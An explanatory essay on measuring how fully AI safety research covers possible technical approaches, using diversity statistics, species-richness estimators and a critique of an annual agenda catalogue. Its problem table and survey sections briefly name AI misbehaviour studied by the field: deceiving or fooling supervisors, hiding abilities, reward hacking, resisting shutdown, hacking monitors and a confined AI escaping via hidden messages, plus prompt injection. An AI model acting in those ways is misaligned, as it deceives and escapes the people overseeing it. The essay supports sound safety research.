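# How to assess whether AI safety research has covered the space of possible technical approaches

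## What it means to cover a space of approaches

AI safety research is technical work to prevent AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Alignment research is the part aimed at making systems pursue the goals people intend. The field's boundaries are partly a matter of choice. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue from the research group Arb, covers work on getting systems to follow instructions, hold good values and remain under control, but excludes misuse, policy and most attempts to hold back AI capabilities.

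Nobody knows which technical idea, if any, will keep very capable AI systems safe, so how widely the field has searched matters as well as how good its leading ideas look. If most researchers work on a few related ideas and those ideas fail together, few alternatives will be ready. Researchers surveyed in 2024 doubted that the field had adequately covered the possible approaches.

An approach is a distinct technical idea for making AI systems safe, whether or not anyone is working on it. A research agenda is a body of work by one or more groups that pursues an approach. The space of approaches contains every approach that could plausibly help, including those nobody has proposed. Coverage is how much of that space has received enough work to show whether the approaches in it help. A gap is a problem or approach that plausibly matters but has received little or no work.

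### The main families of work

Most of the research a newcomer will meet belongs to one of six families. Researchers who work on training methods change the data or rewards a model learns from so that it behaves as people want. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to work out how it produces its outputs. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it will deceive people or hide its abilities. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Theorists study the mathematics and philosophy of agency, goals and learning, and hope their work will still apply to systems unlike today's. Safety by construction means designing a system so that its outputs come with some assurance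 from the start, such as a program with a proof that it meets a formal safety specification.

These families overlap. A researcher may use interpretability tools inside an evaluation, or use evaluation results to choose a training method. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* says that much of the most interesting work ended up under "miscellaneous", and suggests that its categories were wrong or that a tree of categories was the wrong structure. Most taxonomies (schemes for sorting research into categories) use a single axis, either the technical method or the kind of failure it guards against. *The Missing Layer* (2026) instead crosses five technical layers of an oversight system with six concerns, such as robustness and security, to make a grid of thirty cells. Any such scheme creates its own empty categories, so a gap that stands out on the grid may not show up in a list of methods.

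### Three questions about coverage

People who ask whether the field has covered the space of approaches may be asking what share of known problems researchers have worked on, what share of proposed approaches someone has tried, or what share of all possible approaches anyone has proposed.

For known problems, the denominator is a list of problems, and the answer depends on whose list it is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, named five, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out:

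- negative side effects, where a system does damage on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where it exploits flaws in the measure of success;
- scalable oversight;
- safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without dangerous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

The website of the Arb catalogue, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, uses a list of thirteen problems adapted from a 2023 post by the researcher known as davidad. Some closely resemble the five on the 2016 list, but others have no counterpart there, such as the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe system first. Researchers could therefore be working on every item of the 2016 list and still contribute nothing to parts of the longer one. The website also labels its list "noncanonical" and ties it to one particular view of the field,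 so a researcher who rejects that view has reason to reject the list as a measure of coverage.

Checking that someone is working on a problem is also a weak test of coverage. A problem may have a dozen possible approaches, and it would pass this test even if researchers were pursuing only one of them.

For proposed approaches, the denominator is everything that anyone has put forward. That set is finite and could in principle be listed, but the record is patchy. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* relied on public information, mainly papers and blog posts, and says it mostly caught "legible work on legible problems", meaning things a person could already write a paper about. A search of that kind tends to miss half-formed ideas in private documents, which are the ideas most likely to differ from the rest.

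Whether the space has been covered also depends on where one approach stops and the next begins. The same compilers group work into agendas by similar methods, similar aims, or who collaborates with whom. Some agendas are tightly coordinated, but one of the largest, the everyday adjustment of models by optimising their outputs, has no leader, and the people working on it hardly think of it as an agenda. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes several research directions within interpretability, which make different assumptions and can fail in different ways. If interpretability counts as one approach, researchers have plainly tried it, but the answer may vary from branch to branch if each is counted separately.

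Approaches that nobody has proposed have no denominator that anyone could list, since to write one down is to propose it. Philosophers of science have worried about a similar difficulty for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that two known hypotheses might fit the facts while perhaps a thousand others, equally possible, lay beyond what our minds are fitted to conceive. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the point with light. Suppose an experiment rules out the idea that light is a swarm of particles. That does not prove that light is a wave, because nobody has shown that those are the only two options. (Physicists later settled on a quantum description that matches neither picture.)

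The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) summarises his argument that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of reasonable alternatives to the well-established theories of their day, and that each later theory is evidence of what defenders of the earlier ones had missed. Scientists often reason by elimination, ruling out rival theories until one remains. They can only rule out rivals that somebody has thought of, so the remaining theory may have survived because few alternatives were considered.

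The parallel with AI safety is useful but imperfect. Accepting one theory of light usually means giving up another, whereas safety approaches can be combined, and more than one might succeed. Overlooking an approach therefore does less harm if a known one turns out to be good enough, but nobody yet knows whether any of them is.

Failing to find a better approach is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was thorough. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends heavily on social and historical factors, including how a scientific community is structured and how much time has passed. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a good approach remains to be found. If a thorough search would find it nine times in ten but finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If a narrow search would find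 it only two times in ten and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent. A young field whose members share the same training and assumptions looks more like the narrow search, though nobody knows the true odds.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the number of approaches that have received any work, and depth is how far the work on each has gone. Suppose one group publishes a paper on a new lie detector for language models, and the detector catches a small model lying about a few hundred invented facts. The approach now counts toward breadth, but it hasn't been tested in depth, because nobody has checked whether the detector works on a larger model, whether another group gets the same result, or whether a model can be trained to evade it. A single failed experiment would be just as inconclusive, because the model might have been too small or the experiment badly designed.

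A long literature does not guarantee depth either, because a well-studied family of work can still have its main test ahead of it and leave a neighbouring question almost unexplored. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described scalable oversight in 2016 as the problem of using limited human attention well when training AI systems, and later researchers have extended the idea to systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) credits this work with progress in limited scenarios but reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, though a company might use one without documenting it. The paper also reports no known literature on how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research would produce.

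Depth is harder to judge where researchers disagree about what counts as success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises as open questions what a successful interpretability result would be, and whether people could do safety tasks, such as detecting deceptive behaviour, just as well without interpretability. Until researchers can answer these questions, another hundred papers would not show clearly whether the approach helps. A grid can also make coverage look deeper than it is, because a cell with any entry can look full. In one row of the grid in *The Missing Layer*, the alignment column contains Constitutional AI (training a model against a written set of principles), and two other columns contain languages for writing access and policy rules. The paper describes these as fragments, none of which covers the whole row.

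### Why full coverage is not the aim

It would be a mistake to want work on every possible approach, because a researcher could vary a safety method endlessly and most of the variations would interest nobody. Even among approaches that somebody takes seriously, many are probably poor. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* reports that some researchers are confident that most current safety research does not develop robust solutions to the alignment problem. If they are right, spreading people evenly over the existing approaches would mostly add people to approaches that do not work.

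A more sensible aim is for each plausible approach to get enough work to show whether it deserves more. By that standard, an approach that researchers tried properly and then dropped counts as covered, so a useful catalogue lists abandoned approaches as well as active ones.

Concentration on one approach is ambiguous because the number of people working on it can be the same whatever their reasons. Many people may work on an approach because each of them looked at the options and independently judged it the best, in which case pushing some of them elsewhere for the sake of variety would probably make the field worse. They may also work on it because their mentors did, because it suits the available equipment, or because it leads to papers.

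### Entropy and evenness

It still helps to be able to say how concentrated the work is. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory that ecologists also use to describe how individuals are spread across species, reduces a set of shares to one number. If work falls into S categories and category i has a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all S categories and an empty category contributes zero. Entropy is highest when every category has the same share, and its value is then log₂ S. Evenness is the entropy divided by that maximum:

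E = H / log₂ S

Evenness is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one category holds everything. If four categories hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the work, the large category contributes 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.36, and each small one contributes 0.1 × log₂(10), or about 0.33. Dividing the total of about 1.36 by the maximum of 2 gives an evenness of 0.68.

| Shares of the work | Entropy | Maximum | Evenness |
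|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories at 25% each | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| The same, with a fifth category that is empty | 1.36 | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| The 70% category split into seven of 10% each | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1.00 |

The last three rows describe the same research, but adding an empty category lowers the evenness, and dividing the big category into seven raises it to a perfect score. Anyone who reports an evenness figure therefore has to say where the categories came from, and a comparison between two years means little unless the categories stayed fixed. Somebody also had to think of the empty category in the third row before it could lower the score, so approaches that nobody has proposed don't affect the figure.

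### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Evenness describes where work is going. To judge where more of it would help, people in the field often borrow three factors devised for comparing whole causes, such as global health and nuclear risk. Importance is how much is at stake, tractability is how far extra work would help, and neglectedness is how little is being done already. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, defines the factors so that they multiply. (It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* points out.) In outline:

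good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort per extra person)

The percentages cancel, leaving the share of the problem that one more person would solve. Suppose two approaches address equally important problems. Ten people work on the first, and doubling their effort would solve 1 per cent of its problem. A thousand people work on the second, and doubling their effort would solve 10 per cent. One more person adds 10 per cent to the effort on the first approach, solving about 0.1 per cent of its problem, but adds only 0.1 per cent to the effort on the second, solving about 0.01 per cent. An extra person therefore solves ten times as much on the first approach, although it is less tractable. If doubling the effort on the first approach would solve none of its problem, the small number of people working on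 it would be no reason to join them.

80,000 Hours expects extra work to do more good in a neglected area for two reasons. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns usually diminish as effort grows, and work on something new shows whether it was more solvable than anyone thought. But neglect is a good sign only if the reasons for it are bad. Researchers may be ignoring an approach because it is unfashionable, or because several of them spent a month on it, saw that it could not work and never wrote that up.

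The scores, like evenness, depend on how a person draws the boundaries. A carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, so an advocate can raise an approach's score by describing it more narrowly. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it is a forecast. Some of the effort on a problem also comes from people who are not trying to solve it, such as a company that makes its model follow instructions better in order to sell it. 80,000 Hours usually leaves this indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and accounts for it under tractability, because doubling the number of dedicated researchers will solve less if others have already tried many of the promising ideas.

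## Estimating what a search has missed

An evenness score leaves out research agendas that the person counting never came across. Ecologists have the same problem with species, since a few weeks of trapping won't catch every kind of moth in a forest. Statisticians can use the catch to estimate how many species were missed, mainly from how many were caught only once or twice. The same method works on papers sorted into research agendas.

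In a hypothetical example, someone draws 200 AI safety papers at random and assigns each to one agenda. The papers fall into 60 agendas, 8 of which contain one paper and 4 of which contain two.

### The share of work in unseen agendas

A simple way to estimate how much of the work the sample missed comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, who gave much of the credit to Alan Turing. Suppose that f₁ species appear exactly once in a random sample of n animals. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then about

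f₁ / n

The reason is that a new paper is in much the same position as one removed from the sample. When a paper is removed, the other 199 lack its agenda only if it was the sole paper in that agenda, which is true of 8 of the 200. The chance that a new paper belongs to an unseen agenda is therefore about 8 in 200, which means that about 4 per cent of the work belongs to agendas that the sample missed.

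Good noted that the results are more applicable when f₁ is larger, and here it is only 8. By chance it could easily have been 4 or 12, which would have put the estimated unseen share at 2 or 6 per cent.

### The number of unseen agendas

That 4 per cent is a share of the work, and it could be spread over a few agendas or a great many. It is very unlikely to be a single agenda, because one that accounted for 4 per cent of all papers would be absent from a random 200 only about three times in 10,000. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound on the total number of species, now known as Chao1. If the sample contains S species, and f₂ of them appear exactly twice, the bound is

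S + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example this is 60 + 64/8, or 68 agendas.

The formula is easiest to follow if all the rare agendas are equally rare, each appearing λ times on average in a sample of 200 papers. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chances of an agenda appearing zero, one and two times as e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The ratio of agendas seen twice to agendas seen once, f₂/f₁, should therefore be about λ/2. Here it is 4/8, so λ is 1. Similarly, f₁ should be about λ times the number of agendas that never appear, so that number is also 8. Each of those eight would account for about one paper in 200, and together they make up the same 4 per cent.

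The figure of 68 is a minimum because, in practice, some agendas will be much rarer than others. The rarest add to the number unseen, but they almost never appear once or twice, so they have little effect on the formula's result.

No sample can give a matching maximum. Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. Chao's formula gives an estimate of at least 23,800 unused words. Efron and Thisted used a more elaborate method to estimate a minimum of about 35,000, and they stated that no upper bound is possible. Shakespeare could have known any number of words so rare that he would hardly ever have written them down. Similarly, we can estimate from the 200 papers that there are at least 68 agendas, but we can't rule out 680.

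A discovery curve shows the same information as a graph. It plots the number of different agendas found against the number of papers read, and it flattens as repeats become common. Its slope at the end of the sample is the Good-Turing estimate, in this case one new agenda for every 25 papers. *The number of new species covered when a sample is increased* deals with how much further the curve would rise if the sample grew. The standard formula, named after Good and G. H. Toulmin, puts the number of new species in a further sample t times the size of the first at

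f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

where f₃ is the number that appear three times, and so on. Another 50 papers (t = 0.25) should therefore add a little under two agendas. Once t is greater than 1 the later terms can grow very large, so the formula is a poor guide to what a sample several times bigger would find. The order of reading matters too. Someone who reads all the interpretability papers first will see the curve flatten, then climb again as soon as they start on theory.

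### Comparing two lists

A third method, capture-recapture, needs two lists of agendas but no paper counts. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 estimate of how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

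Suppose that one list has 60 agendas, another has 50, and 40 are on both. The first list contains 40 of the 50 agendas on the second, or 80 per cent. If it also contains 80 per cent of all agendas, there must be 75 in total. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ items that share m,

N = n₁n₂ / m

The two lists together name 70 different agendas, so about 5 are on neither.

This simple formula comes with no margin of error, but Webster and Kemp derive one for the case where both searchers try to find everything. For the invented lists, their equations give 5.8 missing agendas with a standard deviation of 3.4, so even under ideal assumptions the true number could plausibly be 2 or 10.

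### How well it has worked on literature searches

Medical researchers have used capture-recapture to check whether systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question, have missed any. Spoor, Airey and colleagues reported an early test in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature* (1996). They searched a single journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, for reports of randomised trials, once through an electronic database and once by hand. From the overlap, they estimated that the journal contained 160 reports (95 per cent interval 158 to 164), about 2 of which both searches had missed. Conditions were close to ideal for the method, because the journal had a fixed set of issues and the researchers had defined what they were looking for.

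Broader searches left more uncertainty. In *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching* (2009), Kastner, Straus and colleagues applied the technique to a review of computer tools that help doctors manage osteoporosis. Searches of four databases had found 1,246 articles that looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, out of an estimated 1,838. After the reviewers read the full texts, 42 articles remained, out of an estimated 49. Kastner and colleagues thought the technique could show how complete a search was, but wanted more studies before anyone relied on it to decide when to stop.

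None of these results shows that the estimates were right, since nobody knew the true totals. A later search provides a partial test, and one estimate did poorly on it. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013, *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*) searched for articles on measuring the quality of care for injured patients. Two databases produced 174 articles and an estimated total of 186, with an interval of 180 to 194. A third database brought the number found to 186, and the estimate rose to 236, with an interval of 211 to 284. The first interval allowed for chance but not for articles that both databases tended to miss. For the smaller set of articles that met the review's final criteria, the estimate rose only from 42 to 43.

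Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Bibliographic Search with Mark-and-Recapture*, came closer to estimating the size of a research field. They took two 2007 reviews of methods for finding communities in networks and kept the directly relevant references, 43 from one review and 55 from the other. The reviews shared 20 of these, which implied a total of about 118 relevant papers, give or take 14. A much longer review from 2010 listed 112 papers from the same period. The agreement is encouraging, but the 2010 review shares an author with one of the 2007 reviews, so the check was not fully independent.

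The estimated number of missed articles can depend as much on the statistical model as on the data. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models applied to the same two systematic reviews. One estimated 82 missing articles in the first review and 140 in the second, while the other estimated 127 and 188.

The best evidence on the accuracy of these methods comes from groups whose true size is known. *Accuracy of Capture-Recapture Estimates of Prevalence* (Hook, Hsia and Regal, 2012) tested six methods on 21 reports, each with three incomplete lists of such a group. The most accurate method was a model that allows for dependence between every pair of lists. Its lower limits were good, but its upper limits were very often "uselessly large". Applied to research agendas, these methods would probably also give a fairly believable minimum but a much less useful maximum.

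### Lists that are not independent

Capture-recapture assumes that an agenda is equally likely to be on the second list whether or not it is on the first. This is unlikely to hold for lists of AI safety research, because the people who compile them read each other's work. Suppose there are 100 agendas. Two independent lists of 60 and 50 would share about 30, and the formula would correctly return 100. If the second compiler starts from the first list and the overlap is 40 instead, the formula returns 75. The two lists would together contain 70 agendas, so they would miss 30, but the estimate would be that they miss 5.

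Loe and Jensen did not use several other reviews because most of them cited earlier ones. They also wanted reviews from about the same date, because the method assumes that the field does not grow between the two counts. Successive editions of a catalogue such as the annual Shallow Review would meet neither requirement.

Even if two compilers don't copy from each other, their lists will overlap too much if some agendas are easier to find than others. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers miss it and then overestimate how thorough they were. For example, Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that medical searches had missed although the databases contained them. Of these, 30 per cent had no abstract, compared with 11 per cent of the references that the searches found, and they were also more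 often old. In AI safety, the hard-to-find group might be work inside companies, or an idea that exists only in a private document. Two lists built from public papers and blog posts could agree almost perfectly even though both omit this group.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one compiler mostly follows theorists and the other mostly follows company laboratories, because their lists will overlap too little. It also happens when the compilers use different names for the same agenda and nobody notices the match. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, treat such missed matches as a major problem with lists of patients, where a typing error can make one person look like two. If four of the 40 shared agendas in the example went unrecognised, the estimated total would rise from 75 to about 83.

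A third list can help, because the overlaps among three lists give some evidence of which pairs depend on each other. But the analyst then has to choose a model of that dependence. *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* (Wesson et al., 2022) warns that a wrong choice can produce incorrect and even implausible totals.

### Splitting and merging categories

Research agendas lack the natural boundaries that usually give biologists good grounds for saying that two moths belong to different species. Both Good-Turing and Chao1 are very sensitive to where we draw the boundaries of rare agendas. The table sorts the same 200 invented papers into agendas in three ways.

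| How the papers are sorted | Agendas seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen share of work | Minimum number of agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 60 | 8 | 4 | 4% | 68 |
| The eight single-paper agendas merged into four pairs | 56 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 56 |
| One six-paper agenda split into six | 65 | 14 | 4 | 7% | about 90 |

The estimate depends on how finely the papers are sorted. Without making any arithmetic mistakes, someone who prefers broad categories could report that nothing is missing, while someone who sees six ideas where others see one could report at least 25 unseen agendas. Whoever sorts the papers should therefore fix the rules before counting, and it would help to have two people sort them separately and publish both results.

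### Uses in AI safety

No published study appears to have applied these estimators to AI safety research agendas. The closest work estimates what tests of AI systems have missed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who runs an AI agent on a series of tasks and records each kind of failure, such as leaking a key or deleting a database. Before release, the developer wants to know the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure.

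If the developer recalculated an ordinary Good-Turing bound after every test and stopped at the first low value, they would often stop too soon, on a value that was low by chance. Li and colleagues' method produces an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simple Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking. A person who reads safety papers until new agendas seem to stop appearing also risks stopping too soon.

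Li and colleagues also suggest that a developer can treat a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. A similar rule for safety research would count an approach as new if it could still work after the known ones had failed. This would tie the categories to the reason for wanting variety, though researchers would often disagree about which approaches would fail together.

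*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good-Turing to estimate how much of what a machine-learning system will meet in use had fewer than some minimum number of examples in its data, or none. Good's formulas allow a similar estimate for agendas, since those that appear exactly once in a sample should hold about 2f₂/n of all the work. In the invented sample that is another 4 per cent, so agendas with one paper or none in the sample account for roughly 8 per cent of the work, which gives a crude measure of the depth of coverage as well as its breadth.

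These methods are better suited to testing an AI system than to surveying a research field, because the developer can draw tasks independently from a reasonably stable stream of requests. In a research field, ten papers from one laboratory on the same idea are not independent draws, and the mix of papers changes from year to year.

### Sampling ideas instead of papers

All these estimates concern work that somebody is doing. Like evenness, they don't account for approaches that nobody has proposed, because the 200 papers would look the same even if there were a thousand such approaches.

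Sampling ideas directly reaches a little further than sampling papers, because it can include ideas that nobody is working on. A researcher could ask 40 people, without letting them confer, for five ideas each on how to keep very capable AI systems safe, then sort the 200 answers and count the repeats. If 10 ideas came up only once, the chance that the next answer would be new is about 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. The participants would need encouragement to write down ideas that seem odd, because most people will offer the respectable ones first.

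The 5 per cent applies only to further answers from the same sort of person. Asking more of them won't turn up an idea that none of them would think of. Frequent repeats may mean that few good ideas remain, or that everyone asked has read the same papers and had the same mentors. Repeats among copies of a single AI model are even weaker evidence that few good ideas remain, because the copies share all their training.

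Asking a second group with a different background would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the first group are alignment researchers and the second are cryptographers and control engineers. If about 5 per cent of the second group's ideas are missing from the first group's list, the low figure is less likely to result from shared training. If 30 per cent are missing, the alignment researchers were drawing on a narrow range of ideas. Somebody would still have to judge whether the extra ideas were any good, because outsiders may suggest things that specialists have already considered and rejected.

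## Lists of research agendas checked against lists of problems

Arb's annual catalogue is the most detailed public search for AI safety research agendas. Its third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, also matches agendas to the problems they might help solve. Readers can therefore take a list of problems and look for those that few agendas address, which tests coverage more directly than estimating how many agendas a search has missed.

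### How the compilers built the catalogue

The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. According to the *Methodology* of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the compilers collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and every post about AI on its sister site LessWrong. They also went through four other people's collections of links, several conference pages and a year of Twitter.

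The compilers' search produced more than 3,000 candidate links, and they included about 800 in the catalogue. Elsewhere on the same page they give these figures as more than 2,000 and about 700, perhaps from an earlier stage. On either count, they rejected roughly two or three links for every one they kept.

They gathered the first 300 or so by hand, then wrote software that used language models to discard irrelevant links and suggest an agenda for each of the rest. The software made systematic omissions, so people reviewed and reclassified the remaining links. That second pass could correct a paper filed under the wrong agenda, but it wouldn't have recovered one the filter had discarded.

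The compilers sorted the links into about 70 agendas by splitting or merging the previous year's categories. They are not specialists in most of the subjects, and they spent about two hours on each entry. Ten friends who work in AI safety reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and the compilers then asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best. Several of the people they thank, such as Neel Nanda and Alex Turner, also appear in the entries. Researchers are more likely to spot a mistake in an account of their own work than to notice that an agenda they have never heard of is missing.

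The catalogue had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers attribute the latest increase partly to growth in the field, which they put at around 20 per cent a year, and partly to a more thorough search. Growth at that rate would have added only about 60 links. If their estimate is right, most of the other 440 came from the more thorough search, so the 2024 edition must have missed a lot of work that already existed. But many of the extra links may be further papers on agendas the compilers already knew about, so the number of missing agendas was probably much smaller than the number of missing papers.

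The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. In the comments below it, one of the compilers wrote that they were thinking of updating the catalogue in real time instead of once a year.

### Matching agendas to thirteen problems

The list of problems comes from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023). He wrote it to explain how his programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem if the programme proved feasible. In outline, people would write a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a powerful AI system would search for a plan inside a sealed computing environment. The plan would leave that environment only with a mathematical proof that it met the specification.

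The Arb compilers made their best guess at which of davidad's problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* gives the totals. In the table, a superintelligence is a system far more capable than any person, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a pivotal process is a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

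| Problem | What it means | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Value is fragile and hard to specify | Human values are complex, and a small error in writing them down could be disastrous | 24 |
| 2. Corrigibility is anti-natural | A system with a goal has reason to resist people who want to shut it down or change it | 6 |
| 3. Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | A system able to prevent a catastrophe may also be able to cause one | 1 |
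| 4. Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | A system that behaves well in training may pursue something else in new conditions | 29 |
| 5. Instrumental convergence | Systems with very different goals may all try to survive and gain resources | 8 |
| 6. Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check the plan | 0 |
| 7. Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | It could deceive or manipulate the people overseeing it | 26 |
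| 8. Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It could break into the programs that monitor it | 13 |
| 9. Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | People may be too far behind to bargain with AI systems over whose values count | 3 |
| 10. Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe | People do terrible things, and a system that resembled them might too | 3 |
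| 11. Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Competition may push a developer to release a system too early | 3 |
| 12. A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself | A confined system might escape, for example by hiding messages in its output | 8 |
| 13. Fair, sane pivotal processes | Preventing a catastrophe should not give a few people unfair power | 4 |

The compilers made 128 assignments, of which 79, or 62 per cent, went to three problems: goals that misgeneralize, systems that fool their supervisors, and values that are hard to specify. The five problems with the fewest agendas received 10 assignments in total. The evenness of the distribution is still about 0.82, so this measure can be high even when some categories are nearly empty.

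Some of this concentration is reasonable. The three crowded problems are broad, and researchers can study versions of them in existing systems. For example, they can train a model in one setting and see what it does in another, but they can't yet test a bargain over values, because that would require a superintelligence.

The totals are also much rougher than they look, because the compilers assumed success and so counted each agenda in full, however unlikely it is to succeed. For example, sparse coding, an attempt to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, counts towards all three crowded problems. Yet the critiques listed in its entry include a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which got negative results with the main sparse-coding technique and gave it lower priority.

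The assignments are not consistent either. The entry on extracting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows but does not say, lists the problem of fooling supervisors. The entry on lie detectors lists no problem, although its researchers are also trying to catch models that deceive people. The entry on control also lists no problem. Control researchers assume that a system may be working against them and look for ways to get useful work from it while preventing sabotage, and at least three rows of the table seem to fit that description.

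Matching an agenda to the wrong problem matters most in rows with few agendas. After the 2024 edition came out, a researcher whose work the compilers had matched to the "value handshake" problem wrote that he would not have put it there. That row had only three agendas in 2025, so one wrong assignment would change the total by a third.

### The problem with no agendas

The zero beside problem 6 could mean that researchers have neglected the problem, that it is badly posed or not technical, or that the compilers classified the relevant work under other problems.

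As davidad describes it, the problem is at least partly technical. He proposes that people check the specification and the scientific concepts it is written in, without trying to understand the plan itself, and let software verify that the plan satisfies the specification. He argues that this is feasible because requirements and scientific principles are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints.

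The catalogue already includes an agenda along these lines, called Guaranteed-Safe AI. It also includes debate between two AI systems before a human judge, a form of scalable oversight. Matching either to problem 6 would have removed the zero. The 2024 edition left the problem out as largely beyond its scope, and the 2025 figure may simply reflect that decision.

Problem 6 is also awkwardly posed, because it assumes that avoiding catastrophe will take a pivotal process. Someone who expects safety to come from many modest improvements by different people over many years has no single enormous plan to check. The catalogue's website gives a different version of the problem, in which plans to solve alignment may be too complex for humans to verify. This is close to the usual concern of scalable oversight, so a researcher could reasonably claim to work on the website's version but not on davidad's.

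For these reasons the zero is weak evidence of a gap. A more plausible gap shows up in the discussion below davidad's post. One commenter doubted that formal checking was feasible even in principle, because a realistic model of the world would have too many possible states. davidad agreed that existing checking methods would probably not scale well. He thought powerful AI could help search for proofs, but that the hard part was building a good framework for modelling the world. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a specification that ruled out AI-generated propaganda so effective that it drove people insane, since recognising it might require a full account of human values. davidad replied that his scheme would penalise plans that pushed the world away from its normal course. The commenter was not persuaded, objecting that almost any useful action has far-reaching side effects.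 The table has no separate row for world-modelling or for specifying particular catastrophes, so a shortage of work on either would be hard to see there.

The totals for problems 3 and 11 are low for a simpler reason, which is that the Arb compilers left out policy research. davidad's answers to these two problems are largely matters of governance, such as international agreement on what a powerful system should be used for and worldwide limits on computing power, so the catalogue would list almost no work on them however many people were doing it.

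### Lists from other starting points

davidad's list suits davidad's programme, which has a proposed answer to every item on it. He may have left out problems that his approach could not address, or that did not arise for it. Other lists begin from different concerns, and an agenda that is marginal on one of them can be central on another.

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report the results of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They work at AI companies, government institutes, universities and charities. The document groups technical research into four areas:

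- risk assessment, which means measuring how likely and how serious a harm is;
- development, which covers specifying, building and verifying a trustworthy system;
- control, which means monitoring a system after it has been built and intervening when necessary;
- societal resilience, or preparing the rest of society for failures and misuse.

Many of the Singapore document's priorities have no counterpart on davidad's list. They include safeguards that survive when someone retrains an openly released model, studies of how much a model would help a person make a biological weapon, and ways to stop chatbots from reinforcing a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs. Another is defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads. In a comment, davidad said that problem 11 included the misuse of superintelligence, but the harms in the document mostly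 involve much weaker systems that people already use.

The Singapore document, in turn, has no section heading or priority by policy area that corresponds to davidad's problems about bargaining with a superintelligence, the dangers of humanlike minds, or the fairness of a pivotal process. The two lists overlap on loss of control. Casper and Mindermann call for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to check that AI systems supervising other AI systems are trustworthy. Both would help with the problem of a system that fools its supervisors.

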